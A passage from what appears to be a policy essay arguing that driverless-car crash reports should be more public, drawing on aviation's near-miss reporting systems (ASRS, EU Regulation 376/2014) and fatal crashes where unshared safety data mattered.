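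The federal crash-reporting order largely lets companies decide what to claim as secret. They can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without these, an outsider can learn that a crash happened but is unlikely to work out why, or whether a later version fixed the cause. Under a better rule, NHTSA would publish all three fields for accidents and withhold only the details that would help someone repeat an attack, until a repair is made or a fixed deadline passes. If the rule applied to every company, none would look worse than its competitors for being more open.

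### How aviation shares its near misses

A 1974 plane crash showed the danger of keeping safety findings private. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood a clearance, and it hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

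Two years later the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who wrote it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Airlines also pool flight data in a separate programme, under rules that keep it from the public, so aviation shares much more among operators than it publishes.

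The EU makes much of this compulsory in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 requires staff to report within 72 hours events that could pose a significant risk, including many that hurt nobody. Their organisation must then analyse any real or potential risk and send the authority its first results within 30 days and, in most cases, its final results within three months. A similar rule for driverless cars would have covered the school-bus violations from the first case and required Waymo to explain their cause as well as report them.

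The American system would be harder to copy because it depends on thousands of pilots who can each report a problem without their employer's approval. In a driverless fleet, one company holds nearly all the recordings, and the only people who see a near miss may be its remote operators and engineers. They would need the same protection from punishment as pilots, including punishment by their employer.

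Someone also has to act on shared reports. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in just over three years. The FAA already had the data but closed the helicopter route only after the collision.
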